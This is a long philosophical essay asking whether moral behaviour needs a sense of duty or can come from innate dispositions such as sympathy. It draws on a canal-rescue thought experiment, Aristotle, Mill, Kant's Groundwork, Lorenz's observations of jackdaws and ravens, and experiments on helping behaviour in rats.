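# Does moral behaviour require a sense of duty, or can innate disposition produce it?

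## What separates doing right from doing right out of duty?

Moral behaviour means doing what morality requires, such as keeping a promise or helping someone in danger. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether it needs a sense of duty, which is the capacity to judge that one ought to do something and to act because of that judgement. Some think that dispositions people and some animals have by nature, especially pity, can produce it without any thought of right and wrong. The disagreement affects how people judge one another and what they can say about infants, animals and machines that behave well.

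Suppose a small child falls into a canal, and any of four passers-by might jump in and pull the child out. The reflex rescuer has a built-in reaction to splashing that makes him plunge in and grab without thinking of the child, much as a puff of air would make him blink. The sympathetic rescuer sees how frightened the child is and cannot stand by. The reward-seeker recognises the child's father, who is rich, and expects a reward. The dutiful rescuer feels little for the child and would rather stay dry, but jumps because he thinks he ought to. The splash reflex is invented, but some simple creatures may help one another in roughly this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) lists ants that rescue trapped relatives among its examples of animals that come to one another's aid.

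All four rescuers act in conformity with duty, which means they do what morality requires, whatever their motive. Only the dutiful rescuer acts from duty, because he does what morality requires in the belief that it is required. Immanuel Kant drew this distinction. His example, included in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business.

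The other motives need names too. An innate adjustment is a built-in disposition, the work of evolution rather than reflection, that produces fitting behaviour without any thought of right and wrong. The simplest kind is a fixed response, a set reaction that a simple stimulus releases, and this is all that the reflex rescuer has. Sympathy means that another's distress or need moves one to act. It differs from empathy, which covers the various ways of sharing or understanding what another feels; a person can share someone's misery and have no sympathy for him, because he seems to deserve it. Inclination is Kant's word for any desire or feeling that moves us apart from the thought of duty. It covers the sympathetic rescuer's concern and the reward-seeker's hope of money alike. (Whether it covers the reflex is doubtful, since a reflex need not involve wanting anything.)

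Sympathy can also motivate a rescue, so the choice is not only between instinct and duty. If a log fell into the canal instead of a child, the reflex rescuer would go in after it, but he would walk past a child stuck silently under a jetty. The sympathetic rescuer would ignore the log and help the silent child as soon as she noticed the trouble, and she would throw a rope if that were quicker than swimming. Sympathy has innate roots, but what she does depends on what the child needs. She may do all this without thinking that she ought to or that it would be wrong to leave. Sympathy therefore lies between a fixed response and a sense of duty, and much of the later argument is about which it resembles more. Real rescuers probably have several of these motives at once, but the example separates them so that each can be examined alone.

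### Four questions about one rescue

The claim that morality requires a sense of duty can mean at least four things, depending on what one asks about the rescue.

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that whoever saves a fellow creature from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. He added that 99 percent of our actions come from motives other than duty, and rightly so, as long as duty does not condemn them. J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected with the example of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him, and Davies thought nobody would call that morally right. Mill replied in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. For Mill, the intention is what the agent wills to do. The tyrant wills a torture that begins with the rescue, so his act differs from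 simply saving someone's life. The motive is the feeling that makes the agent will the act, and it affects the act's morality only if it changes the act.

Mill's reply seems sound about the tyrant, but it has an awkward consequence for the reflex rescuer. If the morality of an action depends entirely on what the agent wills to do, then a plunge that nobody willed may be a lucky event rather than a right action. That is a reason to require that a rescuer have some intention, but not that he have a sense of duty. Neither Mill nor Kant supports the claim that an act is right only when the agent does it from duty, and Kant's shopkeeper charges the right price without acting from duty.

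Whether an act is right is a separate question from whether it has moral worth, which is the credit an agent earns for an act because of why he did it. Kant did claim that moral worth requires a sense of duty, so only the dutiful rescuer's act has it. Mill agreed that motive makes a great difference to our estimate of the agent. In *Duty and Moral Worth* (2015), the Kant scholar Richard McCarty reads Kant as holding that a right act can lack moral worth, and that even a wrong act can have it if the agent sincerely took it to be her duty and did it for that reason. McCarty also thinks Kant had no need to deny that kindness is admirable, because an act of kindness may earn another sort of praise without having moral worth. If so, two people who argue over whether the sympathetic rescuer deserves credit may partly be arguing about which kind of credit they mean.

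The claim that moral behaviour requires a sense of duty can also be about moral agents, beings whom others can properly hold responsible, praise and blame. It then concerns what the agent is capable of rather than the motive for a particular act. Suppose the reward-seeker had recognised a poor man's child and walked on. People would blame him, and "it never crossed my mind that I should help" would be a poor excuse, because he was able to see that he should. A traditional view holds that only beings with this ability are answerable, so it excuses animals and small children. Some philosophers accept this but still allow that animals can act for moral reasons; Mark Rowlands calls such animals moral subjects. Someone can consistently believe that answerability requires a sense of duty and that the sympathetic rescuer, who has one but did not use it, deserves full credit for her sympathy.

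The remaining question is whether the agent will keep acting rightly. Mill also considered this, writing that a motive matters especially when it reveals a settled bent of character from which useful or harmful actions are likely to follow. Someone who rescues people for a reward will not save a child whose parents are poor, and a sympathetic rescuer may be less dependable when she is exhausted or dislikes the person in the water. In this sense, "morality requires a sense of duty" means that only a sense of duty keeps conduct right when circumstances change. Unlike the other versions, this claim is largely a prediction, and evidence about how people and animals behave could count against it. It is not obviously true, since a person with a strong sense of duty but a mistaken idea of what his duty is will consistently act wrongly.

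The answers can differ for the same person. The reward-seeker acted rightly and is answerable for what he does, but he earns little credit and nobody should rely on him. A two-year-old who brings her own blanket to a crying playmate has done something good and perhaps earns some credit, but hardly anyone would hold her to account if she had kept the blanket.

### Two senses of "moral"

The word "moral" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense, in which morality is a code of conduct that some group or person endorses, from a normative sense, in which it is the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. In *Morality*, the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett (2026) distinguishes more simply between what people judge to be good or bad and what actually is good or bad, and notes that cognitive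 science has mostly studied people's judgments. To call an act moral in the normative sense is to approve of it.

Morality in the descriptive sense can conflict with morality in the evaluative sense. A group's code might put loyalty to its own members above everything and require them to let an outsider's child drown. A member who rescues the child breaks his group's morality, in the descriptive sense, but does what is morally right in the evaluative sense.

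The ambiguity causes most trouble when people ask whether some creature "is moral". They may be asking whether it is good, which is an evaluative question, or whether its psychology engages with morality at all, which is a descriptive one. A creature whose psychology does engage with morality could still be bad. When a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, Binti Jua, cradled an unconscious three-year-old who had fallen into her enclosure, people called her heroic and the American Legion gave her a medal. This praise was an evaluation, and it left open what had moved her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animals reports that participants in the debate generally assume that behaviour alone cannot settle the descriptive question, because the right kind of psychology has to lie behind it, but they disagree about which kind that is. An experiment might establish that an infant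 or a rat feels something for a companion in distress, but whether the feeling deserves moral credit is an evaluative question that more data of the same sort would not settle.

### Aristotle's comparison with grammar

The idea that doing the right thing is not enough is much older than Kant. Aristotle reached it in *Nicomachean Ethics* through a puzzle about moral education. He had said that people become just by doing just acts. But if they already do just acts, are they not already just, as people who write grammatically are already grammarians?

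Aristotle answered that even in grammar, getting something right does not prove knowledge. A person can produce something grammatical "by chance or at the suggestion of another". Someone who knows no Greek can repeat a perfect Greek sentence that a friend whispers to him, but he is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar. Similarly, someone who saves a drowning child for a reward may carry out the rescue flawlessly, but the prospect of the reward prompted it. Someone who saves the child by reflex fits the comparison less neatly. If evolution shaped his reaction for that purpose, it is no accident that it suits drowning children. Neither chance nor another's suggestion obviously covers behaviour that is reliably right in this way but does not come from understanding.

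Aristotle then argued that virtue demands more than grammar does. The products of an art have their goodness in themselves: a sentence is correct or it is not, whoever wrote it and why. An act can have every outward mark of justice without the agent's having done it justly. For that, Aristotle set three conditions:

- The agent must have knowledge.
- He must choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.
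- The act must proceed from a firm and unchangeable character.

An art requires only the knowledge. In the case of virtue, Aristotle thought, knowledge counts for little and the other two conditions for everything.

The reflex rescuer fails because he chooses nothing. The reward-seeker also fails, having chosen the rescue for the money. The sympathetic rescuer is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what "for its own sake" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animals takes Aristotle to require that the agent know the act to be virtuous and choose it because it is virtuous. On that reading, a woman who thinks only about the child falls short. The passage itself is looser, since it requires knowledge without specifying of what, and a rescuer who wants the child out of the water, with no further end, might well satisfy it.

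It is also unclear whether the dutiful rescuer does better. Aristotle took the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as a sign of character. A man who abstains from bodily pleasures and delights in doing so is temperate, while one who abstains but resents it is self-indulgent. By this test, a rescuer who jumps in while wishing he could stay dry does not yet have a fully virtuous character. Aristotle's conditions therefore require much more than conformity with duty, but what they add is not quite Kant's sense of duty. They also combine two of the four questions, because requiring a firm character makes dependability part of what earns the credit.

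### "Innate" does not mean unchangeable

Calling a disposition innate means, roughly, that it is unlearned in origin, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) concludes that scientists have never agreed on a definition. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology, the study of animal behaviour, at first counted behaviour as innate if it was constant in form, typical of the species, and developed fully in animals reared alone and without practice. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that rearing an animal without some experience shows only that the behaviour can develop without that experience, not what other influences it depends on. A trait can also be unlearned without being inherited. The paper *Innateness* gives the example of cuts and scratches, which people neither learn nor are born with.

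An innate response can change. Mice that see a dark disc expanding overhead, as if something were swooping on them, freeze or run for shelter even if they have never met the danger. Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, showed mice the disc repeatedly for six days with no ill effect. Afterwards the disc no longer produced a significant rise in freezing or sheltering, and the responses were still weak three weeks later. Mice that had spent the same time in the arena without the disc reacted as before. A day of training that paired the disc with an electric shock brought back the freezing but not the running for shelter.

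The mice lost an unlearned response through repetition, so a disposition that habit can alter may still be innate. This counts against one of Aristotle's arguments. He denied that the moral virtues arise in us by nature because nothing natural can form a habit contrary to its nature, just as a stone thrown upwards ten thousand times will still fall. The finding does not count against his more careful claim that nature fits us to receive the virtues and habit completes them.

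Training raises the same question as instinct. A lifeguard may be drilled until she dives in before she has had time to think. Her disposition is learned, but her plunge may involve no more thought of right and wrong than the reflex rescuer's. Lorenz came to describe natural selection as a kind of trial-and-error learning. Selection preserves variations that worked, much as an instructor rewards performances that worked, and in both cases the inner reasons can vary freely as long as the results are good. Charles Darwin, who believed that habits sometimes become hereditary, remarked that an inherited habit would be indistinguishable from an instinct. Biologists have since abandoned that view of heredity, but the resemblance between habit and instinct does not depend on it.

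Still, someone who was trained to do right can also act out of duty. Aristotle thought training was the ordinary way to become good, and that legislators make citizens good by forming their habits. The lifeguard may have sought out the drill because she believes people ought not to be left to drown, or she may have needed a summer job and absorbed the routine. Her rescues at the pool would look the same in either case. Her motive is more likely to show in a situation nobody trained her for, such as seeing a swimmer in trouble on her day off, at a beach where she doesn't work.

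## How closely can innate behaviour match what morality asks?

An unfamiliar situation can reveal what moves an animal, just as it can reveal what moves a lifeguard. In his lecture *Moral-analoges Verhalten geselliger Tiere* (roughly, "behaviour of social animals that is analogous to morality"), Lorenz described birds, fish and deer that seem to follow rules people would admire. In some cases he or a colleague changed the circumstances to find out what triggered the behaviour. He warned his audience that such comparisons easily go wrong. Fables make the fox a thief and the dove a symbol of peace, but he saw no reason to blame a fox for killing a hare when the head forester does the same. He therefore considered mainly how animals treat their own kind. By calling their behaviour analogous to morality, he meant that it serves some of the same functions, though he thought its physiological basis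 was far simpler.

### Jackdaws that side with the weaker bird

Jackdaws, small crows that nest in crowded colonies, have a strict order of rank in which each bird pecks those below it. A similar order forms when people force unsociable animals to share a small cage, and the lowest animal eventually dies because the others keep beating it and driving it away from food. In a jackdaw colony, the lowest bird survives and can even raise young beside stronger neighbours. Part of Lorenz's explanation was that when two jackdaws fight, every jackdaw nearby becomes ready to fight too, and any bird that outranks both opponents joins in on the side of the lower-ranking one.

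Konrad Lorenz explained the apparent chivalry of high-ranking jackdaws, which side with the weaker bird in a fight, by the fact that each jackdaw is more irritable towards the birds just below it in rank than towards those far below. If the second-ranking bird attacks the ninth while the top bird is watching, the top bird goes for the second, which is the greatest threat to its position, and the ninth gets away. The colony therefore protects its weakest members, although no bird needs to prefer the weak.

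Jackdaws also defend one another's nests. If a stronger bird attacks a jackdaw in its own nest, the jackdaw gives a particular call, and all the others within earshot take up the call and rush to help. Lorenz called this a communal police reaction, and it worked even against the most powerful bird in his colony, a magpie he kept there for years. The magpie outranked all the jackdaws and could easily beat any one of them, but when it tried to get into their nest holes, their massed response soon taught it to stay out.

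### The hand, the cloth and the feather

If a person picks up a jackdaw, any other jackdaw that sees this makes a harsh rattling sound and furiously attacks the hand. Lorenz thought this was a purely innate reaction to very simple stimuli, and he had several observations to support his view. He complained that sentimental animal lovers see it as loyalty to a friend.

Waving a black cloth in the hand provokes the attack just as well, so the birds do not need to see a captive or hear one cry out. A jackdaw carrying a scrap of black silk or a black feather to its nest can also provoke it, so the "defenders" may attack a member of their own flock that has done nothing wrong. Lorenz also had a very tame jackdaw that was devoted to him and hated all other jackdaws, yet it attacked him when he picked one of them up. The common stimulus was something black that dangled softly while a living creature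 carried it.

This is a fixed response in the sense of the canal example. It presumably works well in ordinary life, because a limp black thing held by another creature will often be a jackdaw in trouble. The cloth alone does not quite prove the point, since imitations fool people too. The sympathetic rescuer might jump into the canal for a shop-window dummy, but she would give up once she saw that nobody was in danger. The feather is stronger evidence, because the jackdaws attack a bird that is openly carrying nest material. It would also help to know what they do when a real captive doesn't fit the pattern, such as a white jackdaw, or a black one caught in a wire with nobody holding it, but Lorenz did not report such a test. If they ignored the captive, they would resemble the reflex rescuer who walks past the silent child.

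Lorenz emphasised that the reaction is "anonymous", meaning that it does not depend on who is in trouble, and he thought the same was true of monkeys. An acquaintance, Rolf Woerner, had reared two rhesus monkeys that were very attached to him. When Woerner put a weaker monkey in with them, they tormented it so badly that he decided to remove it. The pair joined in as he chased it with a net. But when he caught it and it screamed, they instantly attacked him, and the female bit him across the nose and cheek, leaving a permanent scar. Lorenz concluded that defending a companion is as blind a reflex in monkeys as in jackdaws.

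That conclusion seems too quick. A person might also rush to help a screaming neighbour whom he detests, and others would think better of him for it. Helping regardless of who the victim is may be a sign of either reflex or impartiality. The jackdaws' reaction looks like a reflex because it occurs even when there is no victim, and the incident with the monkeys does not show whether they would react in that case too.

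### Deer and ravens that hold back

Innate behaviour can also resemble obedience to a prohibition. Before fighting, rival fallow stags walk side by side in a stiff parade step, rocking their antlers in time. Then they suddenly turn and clash antlers. Lorenz described a film by Horst Siewert in which one stag turned without its rival noticing, and its antlers almost struck the rival's unprotected flank. At the last moment the first stag braked, raised its head, trotted forward until it was level with its rival again, and resumed the parade. Soon afterwards both turned together and fought in the usual way.

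A duellist who waits for his opponent to turn round gives up an advantage to follow a rule. Lorenz thought that a stag "cannot" run into its rival's flank, because only antlers facing it trigger the thrust. If so, the stag has no temptation to resist. Lorenz also described male Natal mouthbrooders, fish that fight by ramming each other mouth to mouth. When one is about to hit an exposed flank, it brakes with what looked to him like great effort and agitation. This is closer to self-control, because something opposes an impulse to attack that is already under way. But it need not be a judgement that hitting the flank would be wrong.

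A raven could destroy another raven's eye with one peck, but a strong inhibition prevents it, and tame ravens also spare the eyes of people they know. Lorenz's teacher, the ornithologist Oskar Heinroth, investigated this inhibition with his pince-nez, glasses that clip on to the nose. While he wore them, his ravens kept their beaks away from the lenses, and he could make the birds turn their beaks aside by bringing his face close. As soon as he took the glasses off, the ravens stole and hid them.

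Like the cloth test, this one replaces the thing that matters with a stand-in. It also shows that the raven's inhibition depends on context, since the bird leaves the lenses alone only when they are on a face. Lorenz took the lenses to be dummy eyes, which would mean that the ravens were protecting something that could not be hurt. But the ravens may have been avoiding the real eyes behind the lenses. The cloth test was better because the cloth did not contain a real jackdaw. Putting the spectacles on a carved head with no eyes would have separated the two explanations for the ravens' behaviour.

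### Captive doves and human weapons

Lorenz thought animals could show such restraint without being taught it or having a conscience. In *The Year of the Greylag Goose*, he wrote that animals "do not need a sense of moral responsibility", because under natural conditions their inclinations lead them to what is right. The words "under natural conditions" are an important qualification. In the lecture, Lorenz argued that the strength of an inhibition corresponds to how dangerous an animal's weapons are and how easily its companions can be hurt. Ravens need a strong inhibition, but turtle doves and roe deer do not, because in the wild the loser of their fights can get away.

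In a cage, innate behaviour cannot match what morality asks. Lorenz once caged a male and a female turtle dove together and found that she had torn the feathers and skin from the male's head, neck and back, down to the root of his tail. He also reported that zoos had begun keeping deer in round enclosures so that a pursuer could not corner its victim. The female dove had the same dispositions she would have had in a wood, where they do little harm because weaker doves can fly away. The cage prevented the male from escaping. Whether a creature with such dispositions keeps acting well therefore depends on its surroundings as much as on the creature itself.

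Lorenz thought people have put themselves in a similar position by inventing weapons. Human beings do have inhibitions against killing, but these are weak when they don't know the victim. His example was that even people fond of animals can shoot a hare they have never seen up close, though they could not kill the same hare after nursing it for a while. Modern war makes killing anonymous, and ideologies encourage soldiers to forget that the enemy is human, so the inhibition has little effect. He compared mankind to a turtle dove that a cruel trick of nature has given a raven's beak. The comparison was imperfect, he added, because people invented their weapons themselves. They did so through abilities that he connected with language and with asking oneself questions, and these abilities also make people responsible for what they do. He hoped people would use the freedom that comes with these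 abilities to find the restraint that their instincts do not provide.

Lorenz trusted instinct less than his praise of animals suggests. He thought that an innate disposition could take the place of a sense of duty where conditions remain much as they were when the disposition evolved, but that human beings no longer live in such conditions. He did not want them to rely on reason alone either, and a bad dream about killing some young rats had strengthened that view.

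### What later biologists rejected

Even under natural conditions, innate behaviour only partly matches what morality asks. Lorenz reported that European dogs will not bite any puppy or female, familiar or not, while the sledge dogs that Tinbergen observed in Greenland spare only those of their own pack. The sledge dogs' inhibition resembles the code of the group that would let an outsider's child drown, because neither protects outsiders. In the wild, male lions that take over a pride often kill its cubs.

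The lions are also a problem for Lorenz's explanation of restraint. He reasoned that the species benefits if the defeated stag survives, since it would need him if the winner met with an accident. Most biologists have given up this kind of explanation since the 1960s. If some stags did strike at exposed flanks and fathered more young by disabling their rivals, their disposition would spread even if the species were worse off. Restraint can last only if it tends to benefit the restrained stag or its relatives, perhaps because a stag that starts a more dangerous fight is likely to be wounded. On this view, there is no general reason to expect evolved dispositions to serve the good of others. They do so where the interests of others coincide with those of the animal's own descendants and kin, but the interests of a lion's descendants and kin do not coincide with those of another male's cubs.

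Besides, what benefits a species is not automatically right. The New York Review of Books drew attention to a paper Lorenz wrote in 1942, under the Nazis, in which he called for a "scientifically based race policy" to remove people he considered degenerate and compared them to a cancer in a healthy body. Nothing about jackdaws or deer supports that proposal. It depends on the terrible value judgement that the supposed health of a biological group is the standard of right conduct.

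Critics also objected to the sharp line Lorenz drew between innate and learned behaviour. Brigandt (2004), in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, explains that almost everyone before Lorenz assumed that experience can modify instincts and that flexible behaviour gradually evolved out of them. Lorenz denied both. He broke behaviour down into sequences in which some components were innate and completely rigid and others involved learning. For example, a bird that sees nest material grasps it, and grasping it leads to the movement that fits it into the nest, so the bird builds a nest without having any idea of one. As evidence, he pointed out that a bird will sometimes go through the motions of catching an insect when no insect is there.

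Lehrman and other psychologists attacked this division in the 1950s and 1960s, and mice that lose their unlearned fear of a dark disc are hard to reconcile with it. The division is a particular problem for understanding moral behaviour because it encourages the thought that everything innate must work like the attack on the black cloth and that anything more intelligent must come from somewhere else, while the sympathetic rescuer does not fit easily into either category.

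### Concern for another, or relief from one's own distress?

A father who gets up at night to comfort a crying baby may do it for the baby's sake or to get back to sleep. Comforting the baby serves both aims, so an observer learns little about his motive. It is similarly hard to tell why animals help others. Even if their behaviour is more than a fixed response, they may want to end the other animal's trouble or only to stop feeling upset by it.

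The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2009 work by Nowbahari and colleagues on ants that rescue trapped relatives. A rescue alone is compatible with all three explanations. For ants, the natural explanation to try first is a fixed response to some signal from the victim. Researchers could test this by reproducing the signal with no ant there, much as Lorenz used his cloth.

In *"Altruism" in the Albino Rat* (1962), Rice and Gainer used a crude version of that control. They hung a rat from a hoist in a harness and prodded it with a sharp pencil if it didn't squeal and wriggle. A second rat could lower it to the floor by pressing a bar. Other rats faced a suspended block of polystyrene. There were four groups of ten rats, and half of the forty had earlier learned to press the bar to avoid a shock and then unlearned it. These trained rats pressed an average of 14.7 times for a suspended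 rat and 0.8 times for the block. Untrained rats pressed 17.6 times for a rat and 5.4 for the block.

Rice and Gainer suggested calling this altruism, which they defined as behaviour by one animal that relieves another's distress. The definition doesn't mention motive, so an animal that rescued another by reflex would satisfy it. They admitted that the squeals might distress the rat that heard them, and that the presence of another rat might have made it more active. A comparison with a rat standing quietly on the floor would have tested the second possibility, and they planned one for a later study. Their results rule out few explanations other than a general fondness for pressing bars or lowering things.

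The Encyclopedia also mentions experiments in which rats, pigeons and rhesus monkeys went without food after learning that getting it gave another animal an electric shock. For the rats, this goes beyond the original abstract. In *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, Church (1959) described rats pressing a bar while another rat received shocks, but the abstract does not say that the pressing caused the shocks. At first the rats slowed down only briefly. Church then gave some of them six one-second shocks, each after another rat had been receiving a shock for thirty seconds. After that, another rat's pain slowed their pressing dramatically, and the effect had faded but not disappeared after ten days. Rats shocked at unrelated times slowed down less. The rats had apparently learned to expect a shock when they heard another rat squeal, and Church called their reaction anxiety.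 Watanabe and Ono (1986) found that all their pigeons responded less when a neighbouring bird was in pain, and that this effect also wore off with repetition. The animals in both studies could have reacted this way without any concern for the victim.

The monkeys that Masserman and colleagues studied in 1964 are a harder case because they gave up food when taking it would shock another monkey. Fear of being shocked next does not explain why they avoided causing the shock. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the monkeys may have found the other's reaction more unpleasant than hunger. A monkey that hated the noise but did not care about the other monkey would also have left the food alone.

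Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, tested whether rats would avoid a choice that harmed another rat. Each rat could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. Once it had shown a preference, pressing the preferred lever also gave a one-second shock to a rat in the next compartment. Nine of 24 rats shifted significantly to the other lever, compared with one of 14 when neither lever caused a shock and none of eight when the neighbour was shocked whichever lever they pressed. The rats were therefore reacting to the consequences of their own choice, not just becoming agitated by a neighbour in pain.

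However, fifteen of the 24 rats did not change their behaviour significantly. All the rats had also felt the shock themselves beforehand, which the experimenters found strengthened the effect. Rats switched from a lever that delivered two pellets to one that delivered a single pellet, but not from a lever that delivered three. The experiment also cannot distinguish concern for the neighbour from a wish to be spared its distress, since either motive would lead a rat to choose the same lever. The theory behind the experiment is in fact that harming others is unpleasant because one shares their pain.

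The longest argument has been over rats that free trapped companions. Science News' *He's no rat, he's my brother* reports an experiment in which 23 of 30 rats learned to open a cage to let another rat out, while only five of 40 learned to open an empty one. Matthew Campbell, a psychologist who studies empathy in chimpanzees, commented that opening the door ends the helper's distress as well as the prisoner's. In *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific*, Sato, Tan and colleagues (2015) put one rat in water and let a cagemate open a door to dry ground. The helpers learned quickly, and faster still if they had been in the water themselves. Discover's *Rats Forgo Treats to Rescue a Distressed Cage Mate* (2015) reports that only one helper in eight opened the door when both compartments were dry. Rats that could choose between the door and a treat generally let the wet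 rat out first.

The helpers may have wanted company. American University's *Are Rats Empathetic?* describes a maze designed to rule out this explanation, in which a rat could release either a dry rat or a wet one and would have company either way. The rats preferred to release the wet one, which seems to support Sato and colleagues. But further experiments by the same laboratory traced the preference to a combination of the released rat's company and the attraction of being near the pool. Researchers elsewhere tried the soaking task with sixteen rats, and none opened the door.

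Other results make it unlikely that rats help only for company. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour, describes rats that opened a door for a soaked rat even though it escaped into a separate chamber where they could not meet it. It also describes rats that had learned to free cagemates and then opened the cages just as readily when they were empty. This fits with the earlier finding that few rats learn to open an empty cage, if a trapped rat starts the behaviour and habit then sustains it, much as a lifeguard's drill can become automatic.

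*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports a more direct test of what makes rats help. Rats given an anxiety-reducing drug still opened a container to get chocolate, but they did not free a trapped cagemate. The drug had not left them unable to open things, and it should not have removed a wish for company, so it seems that a rat must be upset to help. This favours Campbell's account over the one based on company, but it does not exclude concern for the other rat. Being upset may be how concern for another moves an animal to act, and a sympathetic person on a strong sedative might also stay on the canal bank.

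A better test would give the helper an equally easy way to escape the other's distress, such as a second door into a quiet room. A rat that wants only relief has no reason to prefer the rescue, particularly if the rescue takes more effort. If a rat still regularly freed its companion, without meeting it afterwards, relief would be a poor explanation. A rat that left for the quiet room would be harder to interpret, since people who care about others sometimes walk away too.

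## Why did Kant hold that only action from duty has moral worth?

Even if an experiment showed that rats free trapped companions out of concern for them, the rescues would have no moral worth by the standard Kant set out in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The same applies to help that people give from that motive.

Kant began by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. Courage, intelligence and self-control are good in many ways, but they can make a bad person worse. A villain who keeps a cool head is more dangerous than one who panics, and Kant thought he was also more abominable. Health, wealth and even happiness can make people arrogant. A good will is good because of how it wills, whatever it achieves. Kant thought it would still shine like a jewel if it used every means in its power but bad luck kept it from accomplishing anything. On this view, a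 rescuer who swims as hard as he can but fails to reach a drowning child has as good a will as if he had succeeded.

### Instinct and the purpose of reason

Kant admitted that it seems strange to give a will so much value regardless of its usefulness. He tested the idea by asking why human beings have reason. He assumed that every part of a living thing is the one best suited to its purpose. If nature's purpose for human beings were survival and happiness, reason would be poorly suited to it, because instinct would have guided them to both far more precisely. Kant thought experience supported this, since people who use a cultivated reason to pursue enjoyment often end up less contented, and some come to hate reason and envy those who live closer to instinct. Because reason still influences what people do, he inferred that its true purpose is to produce a will that is good in itself.

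The inference is weak. Natural selection has no purposes, and what it produces need not be the best possible tool. Jackdaws, for example, attack a flock-mate carrying a feather. Instinct can also fail when conditions change, as it did for the caged doves, so reason may help people survive by letting them cope with new conditions. And even if reason did have a purpose other than happiness, that purpose might be knowledge.

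The argument is still useful because Kant conceded in it that instinct can produce good results. He later added that good effects, including the happiness of others, could have other causes and so did not require a rational being's will. Even if an instinct for rescuing saved more children from canals than conscience ever has, Kant would not consider it a good will.

### The shopkeeper, the unhappy man and the philanthropist

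Kant thought that human beings experience what is right as a duty because they have desires that can oppose a good will. A holy will, which has no such desires, would do right without any sense of constraint. To find out what a good will contributes, he looked for cases in which a person has a duty to do something but no desire to do it.

Kant's shopkeeper is an easy case. He charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price, but only because it is good for business. Kant thought this gave customers no reason to conclude that the shopkeeper acted on principles of honesty, or that he loved them too much to favour one over another.

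Motives are harder to tell apart when someone directly wants to do what duty requires. Kant believed that people have a duty to preserve their own lives, but most would do so anyway because they want to live, and he saw no moral worth in preserving one's life for that reason. He then imagined a man whose misfortunes have taken away all his pleasure in life. The man wishes for death but keeps himself alive out of duty, rather than inclination or fear. Kant wrote that only then does the man's maxim have moral content. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, including the act, its circumstances and its purpose.

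Kant's most controversial example is the philanthropist. He described people so sympathetic by nature that they delight in making others happy, with no thought of vanity or gain. He said that their actions are amiable and conform with duty but have no true moral worth. He compared their sympathy to a love of honour, which deserves praise and encouragement when it happens to lead to something useful, but not esteem. Then he supposed that grief has left the philanthropist unmoved by other people's troubles, but that he tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps them solely from duty. Kant thought that this action was his first to have genuine moral worth. He said the same of a man who is cold by temperament but helps because he ought to.

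Kant denies moral worth to the cheerful philanthropist's help because the philanthropist does not act out of duty. The same reason applies to the sympathetic rescuer at the canal. Their motives differ somewhat, since she may think only of the frightened child while he enjoys other people's contentment partly because he has brought it about, but neither acts out of duty.

### The argument from accident

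Kant did not number his premises, and an important one comes from his preface rather than from the discussion of the examples. In order, they are roughly:

1. Only a good will is good without limitation, and its goodness lies in how it wills, not in what it achieves.
2. An act has moral worth only if it expresses a good will.
3. When an act expresses a good will, it is no accident that the act is right.
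4. When someone acts from inclination, it is an accident if the act is right.
5. People act either from inclination or from duty.
6. So only acts from duty have moral worth.

Kant supported the fifth premise by describing the will as standing at a crossroads between a principle of reason and the incentives that experience provides, among which he counted sympathy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, he assumed that nature governs the wills of all nonhuman animals through instincts, impulses and desires. A moral agent, by contrast, is autonomous, meaning she gives herself the moral law and can move herself to follow it. If sympathy belongs with the impulses, then people who help out of sympathy are not using this ability, though they have it and other animals do not.

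The fourth premise needs the most support. In the preface, Kant wrote that conformity with the moral law is "only contingent and precarious" unless the act is done for the sake of the law. He said that other motives will sometimes produce lawful acts, but more often unlawful ones.

This argument is convincing in the shopkeeper's case. Suppose he moves to a village with no other shop, and a child who cannot count comes in alone. Nobody would find out if he overcharged her, so he does. He wants what he wanted before, but fair prices no longer bring him the most profit, which shows that his earlier honesty depended on market conditions.

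The argument is less convincing about sympathy. The sympathetic rescuer is moved by the child's danger, which is also why someone ought to help, so it is hardly a coincidence that she does what duty requires. Sympathy can still lead someone to act wrongly. The philosopher Barbara Herman imagined someone who sees a person struggling with a heavy load outside an art museum late at night, and kindly helps a thief get away with a stolen work. The example shows only that a wish to help does not, by itself, exclude helping someone to do wrong. If the helper does not know that the work is stolen, a dutiful person could make the same mistake. If she does know, she may also sympathise with the people who are losing it. Kant claimed that motives other than duty lead more often to unlawful acts than to lawful ones, but he gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to believe of sympathy.

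### Can sympathy be just as reliable?

On one reading of Kant, a motive that leads to right acts unreliably leads to them only by accident. Satne (2013), in *Reliability of motivation and the moral value of actions*, explains that a motive can be unreliable because of its content, if what it moves people to do is sometimes wrong. It can also be unreliable because it is weak, changeable or absent when needed. Critics of Kant, including Bernard Williams and Lawrence Blum, have argued that a sense of duty has no advantage in this second respect, since its strength also depends on a person's character and circumstances. Grief might weaken the conscience of Kant's philanthropist as well as his sympathy. Sympathy sometimes leads people to do wrong, but most of what it leads them to do is right, so it could be the more reliable motive overall.

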